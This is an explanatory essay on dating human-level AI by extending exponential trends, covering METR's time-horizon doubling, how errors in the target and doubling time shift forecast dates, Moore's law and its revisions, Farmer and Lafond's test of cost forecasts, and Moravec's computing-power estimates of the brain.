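# Can one exponential trend date human-level AI? Doubling-time forecasts and their limits

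## How a doubling time is turned into a date

A doubling-time forecast dates a future event by extending an exponential trend. The forecaster works out how long a quantity takes to double, decides what level of it would amount to the event, and extends the growth until it reaches that level. In artificial intelligence, the event is usually human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do about as well as they do. Forecasters have extended trends in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and, more recently, the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own.

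The method is appealing largely because it needs no theory of intelligence, and anyone with a pocket calculator can apply it. It is harder to judge whether it can support a date twenty years ahead. Much of the difficulty is apparent from the arithmetic alone, before considering any evidence about AI.

### Exponential growth as a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred pounds or a million. That constancy defines exponential growth: the doubling time stays the same if and only if the growth is exponential. With a present level L₀ and a doubling time d, the level after a time t is

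L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary chart this curve lies flat for a long while and then shoots up, and where the bend seems to fall depends only on how someone has drawn the axis. Taking logarithms removes the bend:

log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications. Forecasting a date means fitting a straight line to the data points and finding where it crosses the target.

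The trend that forecasters cite most today came from this kind of fit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) is a paper from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date for about a dozen leading models from 2019 to 2025, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or a little under seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). At that rate the time horizon more than triples in a year.

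### The date formula and its three inputs

Solving the equation for the time at which the quantity reaches its target gives the formula behind every forecast of this type:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(target level / present level)

The number of doublings still to go is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target and the present level. If the target is eight times the present level, three doublings remain, and with a doubling time of two years the date is six years away.

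In METR's forecast, Kwa and colleagues set the target at one month of human work, or 167 hours. The best model in their paper, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The target is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings, which would take about 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling. Counting from o3's release in April 2025 gives a date at the very end of 2028. The paper's own central estimate is mid-2029. Most of the gap probably comes from the starting point, since o3 lies above the fitted line, and starting from the line adds roughly one more doubling.

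The present level also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. When METR had people fix issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, and AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. Measuring the time horizon in maintainers' hours instead lowers the starting point by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which delays the date by 16 to 28 months.

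The choice of target is more openly a judgement. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a month. The first is the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would necessarily exceed human performance at work such as writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that time horizon could pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. Both are sensible, but neither is a reason to choose 167 hours over, say, 2,000. A target of 2,000 hours, or one working year, adds 3.6 doublings, which take about two years. The target also includes a success rate. The task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those at which they succeed 50% of the time, so requiring 80% success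 at the same task length makes the forecast date thirteen to seventeen months later.

The remaining input is the doubling time. For the formula to give the right date, the forecaster must have measured the past rate correctly, and that rate must continue, which careful measurement cannot guarantee.

### How errors carry through to the date

If the true target is f times higher than the forecaster assumed, reaching it takes log₂ f more doublings. The date therefore slips by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ f, whether the target is near or far. An error in the doubling time is worse because it applies to every remaining doubling. With n doublings left, an error of one month moves the date by n months.

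Errors in the target shift the forecast date only a little, which is why Kwa and colleagues could write that their qualitative conclusion holds even if their absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take less than two years at 207 days each. On a slower trend, with a doubling time of two years, the same error shifts the date by about six and a half years.

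The other kind of error is in the doubling time itself, for which METR's confidence interval is 166 to 240 days. With 6.5 doublings to go, the two ends of that interval put the target 3.0 and 4.3 years away, which is a tolerable spread. With 34 doublings to go, they put it 15.5 and 22.3 years away, a gap of nearly seven years, even though METR measured the trend to within about a fifth. Getting the doubling time wrong by 20% moves the date as much as misplacing the target by a factor of two and a half when 6.5 doublings remain, and by a factor of more than a hundred when 34 remain.

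These figures cover only measurement noise. The paper's 80% interval for the one-month date is about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues say the interval leaves out possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, which together make up most of their uncertainty.

### Twenty years, counted in doublings

Over twenty years, slow and fast trends lead to very different task lengths. The table shows the task length each trend reaches after twenty years, starting from a task that takes a person one hour and counting a working month as 167 hours.

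| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth factor | The one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | 32 | four working days |
| 2 years | 10 | about 1,000 | half a working year |
| 1 year | 20 | about 1 million | about 500 person-years |
| 7 months | 34 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 10 million person-years |

If the time horizon doubles every two years, then after two decades it is still the length of a recognisable piece of work. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches the length of a single task that would occupy a hundred thousand people for a century. It isn't clear that such a task exists, and no one could measure a model against it, because measuring a time horizon means timing people on tasks of about that length. The longest tasks in METR's collection took people some 30 hours.

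This is a reason to measure forecast distance, meaning how far a forecast reaches beyond the last data point, in doublings rather than years. Doublings also allow a direct comparison with the evidence. METR's record spans a factor of 3,300, or just under twelve doublings, from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a time horizon of two seconds, to o3, at 110 minutes. Reaching a time horizon of one month would take another 6.5 doublings, about half as many as the record contains. Extending the trend for twenty years would take 34, nearly three times as many as the record contains. Stating the distance as twenty years hides this, because the number of doublings in twenty years depends on the trend.

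At seven months per doubling, a target a million times above the present level is less than twelve years away. So if the trend holds, any target that describes work people actually do will be reached early. A forecaster who accepts the seven-month doubling time but still expects human-level AI in twenty years has to think either that the trend will break or that "human-level" means doing ten million person-years of work, and nobody uses the term that way.

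### Three shapes beyond the last data point

A growing quantity can follow three broad paths. It may keep growing exponentially, in which case the formula's date is right. It may look exponential at first and then level off towards a ceiling, with each doubling taking longer than the last. The formula's date is then too early, or the target is never reached. Or growth may be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, so that the line bends upwards on a logarithmic scale and the formula's date is too late.

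Over a limited stretch of noisy data the three can look the same, so a forecaster cannot tell from a good fit to past data which one the trend follows. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit trend extrapolation with resting on observable data, and note that similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields. Their main objection is that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

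Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models specifically to act as agents, or using AI to automate AI research, could speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. They also note that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI) could technically have an infinite time horizon. If human-level AI means a system that can finish any task a person could, however long, then the target is infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches it. To get a date from the formula, the forecaster has to choose a finite target instead.

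### What forecasters mean by human-level

That number has to come from a definition, and the definitions in use differ widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same name for a much stricter definition. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents were asked when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Sarma and colleagues at one point confuse the two, attaching Müller and Bostrom's definition to dates that AI Impacts' respondents gave for the stricter one.

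Their review lists several more definitions. One, from OpenAI's charter, is performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters require an AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten cognitive domains taken from human psychometrics, with a well-educated adult as the standard, and put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder". Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding.

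Few of these definitions can go into the formula as they stand. A score that ends at 100% cannot keep doubling, and "most economically valuable work" is not a value on a scale. A forecaster needs a quantity that can grow without a built-in ceiling, and must then choose a value of it to represent the definition. METR chose one month, though it calls the result a one-month time horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. The formula also dates, at best, when a capability first exists. Sarma and colleagues separate that date from wide deployment and from measurable effects on the economy, and point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

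### Where current forecasts stand

Median expert forecasts currently fall around the middle of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026 with its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, while the superforecasters' median was 2047. AI Impacts'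 latest survey dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in 2016.

The years 2050 and 2042 are not directly comparable. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. AI Impacts' 2042 is the year by which the overall probability reaches one half. It also depends partly on how analysts processed the survey answers. Respondents gave three pairs of year and probability, and analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, then pooled the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts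 of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

The wording of the question changes the answer more than any of this. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the 50% year was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply could already fill every occupation. AI Impacts does not claim to know why the gap is so large. At the other extreme, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of 103 researchers polled online by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. The poll is small, but for those respondents the number of remaining doublings in the formula is zero.

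The formula can also be run backwards to find the doubling time a forecast implies, given its date, the present level and the target. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months each, in line with METR's long-run trend. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, now spread over three or four years, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years. Medians from two separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but the panel as a whole seems to have expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow sharply. Before the survey closed, METR published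 a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. From there, a constant seven-month doubling time reaches eight hours in early 2027.

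## Moore's law and a test of trend forecasts on 53 technologies

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two, is the best-known doubling-time forecast in technology. Moore set an end date for his forecast, later checked how it had done, and then changed the rate. One famous success like this is poor evidence about trend forecasts in general, because people forget the ones that failed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran a broader test in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past data alone and measuring how far the forecasts missed.

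### Moore's forecast and his revision of it

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. His article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) is about the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) that gives a chip the lowest cost per component. A chip with fewer components makes poor use of the manufacturing process, and adding more leads to defects in too many chips. In 1965 this number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

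According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, dated 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, so the data covered about six doublings, and he forecast ten more.

Moore's forecast was close. He recounts in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that the most complex chip on his 1975 chart, an Intel memory, had about 32,000 components. That is half the number he forecast, which puts the chip one year behind at one doubling a year.

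Moore's 1975 speech *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* splits the increase in components per chip since 1959 into factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, for a combined 640-fold increase. Yearly doubling implied an increase of about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that engineers had removed wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without it, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

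Moore's analysis was more accurate than the forecast he drew from it. An increase of 640-fold in sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, written some thirty years later, gives 21 months as the average since 1975. But Moore rounded the figure to two years. He also predicted that yearly doubling would continue for another five years before slowing, because he knew that Intel was preparing larger memories of the same type. Those memories lost data when alpha particles from their own packaging struck them, so Intel never sold them, and the slowdown began at once. Twenty years later, Moore attributed his error to having too much information.

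Many people quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American (*Gordon E. Moore*) that he never gave that figure. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000-fold growth and doubling every two years gives about 1,000-fold, so the misquotation alone changes the result by a factor of ten.

### What the missed slowdown would have cost

Suppose someone in 1965 had extended the line for twenty years instead of ten. Doubling every year for twenty years multiplies the starting level by 2²⁰, or about 1,050,000. The actual level doubled roughly every year for the first ten years and every two years for the next ten, which multiplies it by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The forecast for 1985 would have been too high by a factor of about 32.

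The forecast's error in years depends on how it is measured. In 1985 chips had only reached the level forecast for 1980, so they were five years behind schedule. The millionfold increase arrived in 1995, ten years late, because each of the five missing doublings by then took two years.

Moore foresaw the slowdown only when he broke the trend into its sources and found that one of them was running out. The five points could not have revealed it, because a straight line would have fit them equally well whether or not the trend later slowed.

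### Why the doubling continued

Chip density went on doubling for decades at the slower rate, partly because the industry worked to maintain it. Moore (2006) recounts in *Moore's Law at 40* that nobody analysed the pace at first. Companies then noticed that a new generation of manufacturing technology, with twice the density, arrived about every three years, and they tried to keep that up. An industry-wide roadmap made the pace a formal goal. Since a company that fell behind had slower and more expensive chips than its rivals, each tried to get ahead, and the interval shortened to two years. Mollick (2006) calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore himself, in a remark reprinted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, said it had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

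Doubling chip density every two years took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their finding that semiconductor research productivity fell 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. The industry therefore had to double its research effort about every decade to keep the doubling time at two years. With recent productivity and only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each doubling would take about 36 years.

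Bloom and colleagues attribute the straight line on the chart to rising research effort and falling research productivity, which happened to balance, rather than to a property of the technology. A forecaster who extends the line is therefore also predicting that research effort will keep growing.

Moore noted in 1995 that a production machine had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He also extrapolated the semiconductor industry's share of world output from about 0.1% in 1986 to 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. He concluded that the industry's growth had to slow and that finance would increasingly control the rate of technical progress.

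### Clock speed and other trends that stopped

Moore's 1965 article also explained that chips could become faster as they became denser, because a smaller circuit can run at a higher speed for the same power per unit area. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to the product of its capacitance, its switching frequency and the square of its voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k and lower the voltage in proportion, the capacitance falls by a factor of k and the square of the voltage by k², while the frequency can rise by a factor of k. Power per transistor then falls by a factor of k², as does the transistor's area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

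In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, because the transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Moore describes part of the problem in the 90-nanometre generation of that time, whose insulating layer was at most a couple of molecules thick, so electrons tunnelled through it. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of k and raising their frequency by the same factor leaves the power per transistor unchanged. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre rises by k². Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

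During the 1990s clock speeds doubled roughly every two years. Extending that trend from 3 gigahertz in 2004 gives about 3,000 gigahertz in 2024, when the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6. Density and clock speed had risen together for decades, but density kept rising after the clock-speed trend stopped. Several forecasters have dated human-level AI from the price of computing, which depends on both.

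Moore made a worse forecast in the same 1975 speech that revised his law. He expected silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to keep growing as fast as they had, which a colleague later calculated would mean a 57-inch wafer in 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the wafers in use were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches. At the forecast rate, from 3 inches to 57 in 25 years, wafers would have reached 12 inches by about 1987. The forecast size was less than five times the actual size, but the date was off by about thirteen years because the forecast trend doubled only about every six years.

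Forecasts by other people in the industry had equally mixed results. Moore recalls a 1964 panel of executives at which Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would produce 750 million logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse forecast 250,000 gates on one wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola forecast that a processed wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total to make. Moore thought Haggerty's forecast was perceptive and Knowles's was ridiculous, but Knowles was right and Haggerty was far too low. Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and wafer size.

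Cases like these show that a trend can last or stop, but they cannot show how large forecast errors usually are, because anyone can pick cases to suit an argument. Estimating the typical error requires applying one forecasting rule to many technologies.

### Forecasts from past data alone

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They used the data that were available, which mainly covered chemicals but also included computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. They then dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The costs of the remaining 53 fell at rates from about 1% a year for carbon black to 84% a year for DNA sequencing (both in natural-log terms).

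The test is a hindcast, meaning that each forecast starts from a past year and uses only the data up to that year. Each forecast simply extended the average of the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost. Repeating this for every possible starting year, up to twenty years ahead, gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

To judge whether the errors were large, they needed a model of how costs move. Writing y for the logarithm of the cost, they assumed that

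y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from a straight-line fit in its treatment of surprises. On a fitted line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the next year returns to the line. In a random walk the next year starts from wherever the bad year ended, so shocks accumulate.

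The size of the forecast error follows in three steps. Suppose the forecaster has data on m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead (the forecast distance).

The estimated drift is the average of m changes, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ², so not knowing the true rate contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

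During the τ years of the forecast, τ new shocks arrive, each with variance K². Their sum has variance K²τ.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows in proportion to the forecast distance τ, and the second grows with its square. The two are equal when the forecast distance equals the length of the record (τ = m). Beyond that point, most of the error comes from measuring the rate on too short a record.

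### How well the formula fitted

The errors grew with distance almost exactly as the formula says, but the average squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. Good and bad years then come in runs, which makes a short record more misleading and leaves fewer chances for shocks to cancel out. For long forecasts the correction multiplies the error variance by roughly

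1 + 2(m−1)θ / [m(1+θ²)]

With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly all distances up to twenty years. The authors chose that value because it matched, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. Averaging the values of θ estimated for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which the tests rejected as too low. Some of the apparent carry-over may therefore be something else, such as changes in the underlying rate.

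Forecasts far into the future tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. There was some evidence of bias in longer forecasts, but it came from much less data.

With a five-change window, only nine of the 53 records are long enough for a twenty-year forecast. Their lengths allow 121 such forecasts, including 54 for the price of American milk, 30 for magnesium and aluminium, and 25 for transistors and computer memory. Farmer and Lafond found that their results were qualitatively unchanged when they gave each technology equal weight or removed half the technologies at random. Even so, the evidence at twenty years comes from very few products, most of which improved by only a few per cent a year.

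Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they would if each trend's rate were constant. If rates had drifted a good deal over time, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

### A twenty-year forecast of a seven-month trend

The formula can roughly estimate the error in a long AI forecast. METR's time-horizon data from 2019 to 2025 give about six yearly changes, so m = 6. For a forecast τ = 20 years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 400/6, or 86.7. Farmer and Lafond tested no measure of AI capability, so we have to assume a value for K. If K is 0.5, the variance is 21.7 and the standard deviation is about 4.7 in natural logs, which means the level could easily be 100 times higher or lower than forecast.

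A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logs. At that rate, the hundredfold error in the level, which is 4.7 in natural logs, corresponds to an error of only 3.9 years in the date (4.7 / 1.19).

The result depends on K, and 0.5 is a generous assumption. The relevant quantity for the date is K divided by the yearly growth, because K measures how far the trend wanders and the growth rate determines how quickly it makes up that distance. This ratio is 0.48 for transistor costs, which are among the steadier technologies in the sample, 0.84 for computer memory and about 1 for DNA sequencing. Assuming a K of 0.5 for the time horizon gives a ratio of 0.42, which would make AI progress steadier relative to its speed than the fall in transistor costs. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster technologies are noisier, and they fitted two curves to the relation. Extended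 to a seven-month doubling time, the curves give K values of 0.57 and 0.92. The table shows the twenty-year forecast under each assumption.

| Yearly noise K | Carry-over θ | Standard deviation (natural logs) | Factor in level | Years ahead of or behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (assumed) | 0 | 4.7 | about 100 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 0.63 | 6.1 | about 460 | 5.2 |
| 0.57 (power-law fit) | 0.63 | 7.0 | about 1,100 | 5.9 |
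| 0.92 (straight-line fit) | 0.63 | 11.3 | about 80,000 | 9.5 |

The last column understates delays because, as in Moore's case, the missing doublings also take longer when progress is slow. An outcome one standard deviation from the forecast puts the target 17 or 25 years away instead of 20 in the first row, and 13 or 38 years away in the last. Even these figures assume that K is known. A forecaster who estimates K from the same six changes should expect the squared error to be two-thirds larger.

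Forecasts of near targets are much less uncertain. For METR's target of a one-month time horizon, 3.7 years away, the first row's assumptions give a standard deviation of about one year. The 80% interval is then about two and a half years wide, close to the two years that Kwa and colleagues gave.

If the process that produced the past data continues, the forecast date is fairly robust, far more so than the forecast level. A forecaster who expects a fast trend to reach its target in twenty years may be wrong by several years, perhaps by ten or more, but the trend will still reach the target. The main risk to the forecast is a change in the underlying process.

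The same formula can test whether Moore's slowdown was larger than an ordinary forecast error. For a forecast twenty years ahead, based on six yearly changes and the noise that Farmer and Lafond found in transistor costs (0.24), the standard deviation is 2.9 in natural logs after the correction for carry-over, a factor of about 19. A forecast that missed the slowdown would have been off by a factor of 32, or about 1.2 standard deviations. So for someone with six years of data, a halving of the growth rate after ten years is an ordinary miss. The halt in clock speed was a more unusual one, because fifteen years of data narrow the range, and a 500-fold error is then nearly three standard deviations at the same level of noise.

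### Wright's law and the growth of production

In the general form of Moore's law, progress depends on time. An older rule, Wright's law, ties it to production experience instead. Under this rule, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If Wright's law describes the true cause, a forecast based on dates works only while production keeps growing at its usual rate.

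Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two rules on 51 products, using the same kind of hindcast. The rules performed about equally well, even though they gave Wright's law the actual later production figures, which no real forecaster has. If the logarithm of total production grows by a constant r each year, and costs respond to it with strength ω, then the logarithm of the cost changes by ωr each year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. The formula for the error variance is also identical. Total production of most of the products had grown along a smooth exponential, so it was hard to distinguish the rules using these data.

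Two other comparisons of Wright's law and Moore's law, both quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019), reached different conclusions. Nagy and colleagues, with data on 62 technologies, found Wright's law slightly ahead, while Magee and colleagues, with data on 28 technical domains, considered Moore's law more fundamental.

The difference is visible only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. If production doubles every three years, costs halve about every nine. If production then slows to a doubling every six years, Wright's law implies that costs will take over eighteen years to halve, whereas a forecaster using the calendar would still expect nine. Bloom and colleagues likewise trace a steady trend to an input that kept growing, in their case research effort.

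Inputs may also be less regular than costs. Farmer and Lafond remark in an appendix that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Their own example, solar power, has since grown enormously but fallen below its exponential trend. They found that if the trend continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of all energy.

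### From product costs to AI capability

Forecast errors measured on polyethylene and milk may not apply to AI. But Farmer and Lafond's technologies have very little in common, and a single formula described the errors for nearly all of them once each was given its own drift and noise. That is a reason to use the formula as a starting point for a trend about which nothing else is known.

The first difficulty is that METR's trend, at 1.19 a year in natural logs, is faster than that of any of the 53 technologies, including DNA sequencing at 0.84. Only five technologies in the sample improved by more than 12% a year, and of those only transistors and computer memory have records long enough to test a twenty-year forecast. The cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months, or some 14 times in twenty years. METR's trend implies 34 doublings over the same period, far more than the data on any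 technology in the study can test.

The measurements also differ. A tonne of ammonia is the same product in 1960 and 1970, and its price is in dollars. Even in their data, Farmer and Lafond had trouble with products such as television sets, whose quality rose while their prices fell, and they regarded finding a unit that stays the same over time as a general problem for technology forecasting. The time horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses and which people it times, as the gap between contractors and maintainers showed. The trend also includes only the best models to date, so a disappointing release doesn't affect it, whereas a bad year shows up in cost data as a rise. This can make AI progress look smoother than it is, and K look smaller.

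Changes in the process behind a trend are harder to handle. Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend's rate. They did not exclude these breaks, so the forecast errors they measured include the errors the breaks caused. They concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to defeat forecasting. This is the paper's most encouraging result for AI forecasters.

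But the way they chose the sample weakens the test. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then stopped falling could be excluded, along with its worst forecasts. Someone extending the time-horizon trend today cannot select in this way, because whether AI will keep improving is part of what they have to predict.

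## Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra: forecasts from computing power and the brain

Forecasters have used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive since the 1970s, and some of their dates are now close enough to check. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each estimated how many operations the human brain performs per second. They then extended the trend of falling computing prices to predict when a cheap computer could match that number, which both expected in the 2020s. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level system. She forecast three separate quantities instead of extending a single trend.

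### Moravec's scaling from the retina

Moravec worked on robot vision, so he began with a part of the nervous system whose job he knew how to program. The human retina, Moravec (1998) explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sends the brain about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and renews them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to compute one such signal. Matching the retina therefore takes

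1,000,000 signals × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the usual measure of the time). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the shakiest. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his 1988 book *Mind Children* scaled by the number of neurons and reached 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Yet the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹². Scaling from the same retina by neuron count or by volume can thus give estimates a hundred times apart, a difference of 6.6 doublings, or about thirteen years at a two-year doubling time.

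Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, which is one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two sides evenly matched. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

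He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). That gives one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio that computer buyers had kept to for decades.

### The price of the machine

Over thirty years Moravec's dates moved by decades, mainly because he kept changing how much he expected someone to spend on the machine. Moravec recalls thinking in 1974 that the brain needed 10¹² operations per second, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that available computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, but still suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an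 Apollo programme for AI, and allowed twenty years for a supercomputer to reach the required power. In his 1988 book he assumed a $10,000 machine and gave 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he assumed a $1,000 machine and gave a date before 2030.

These forecasts agree better than they seem to. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving every 18 months. At that rate, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds 6.6 doublings, or ten years. Cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds 21.5 doublings, or 32 years. Together, these changes move the forecast from 1984 to 2026. Any forecast based on the price of computing also assumes a level of spending, and in Moravec's case that assumption affected the date more than his estimate of the brain did.

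The date formula can reproduce Moravec's 1998 forecast. He says AI programs then ran on about 500 MIPS, which left a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, to go. A two-year doubling time, which held for decades after the war, gives 2033. The 18-month doubling time of the 1980s gives 2024, and the 12-month doubling time he saw in the late 1990s gives 2016. Moravec named the 2020s, between the extremes. The machines probably cost more than $1,000, so all three calculated dates are a little early.

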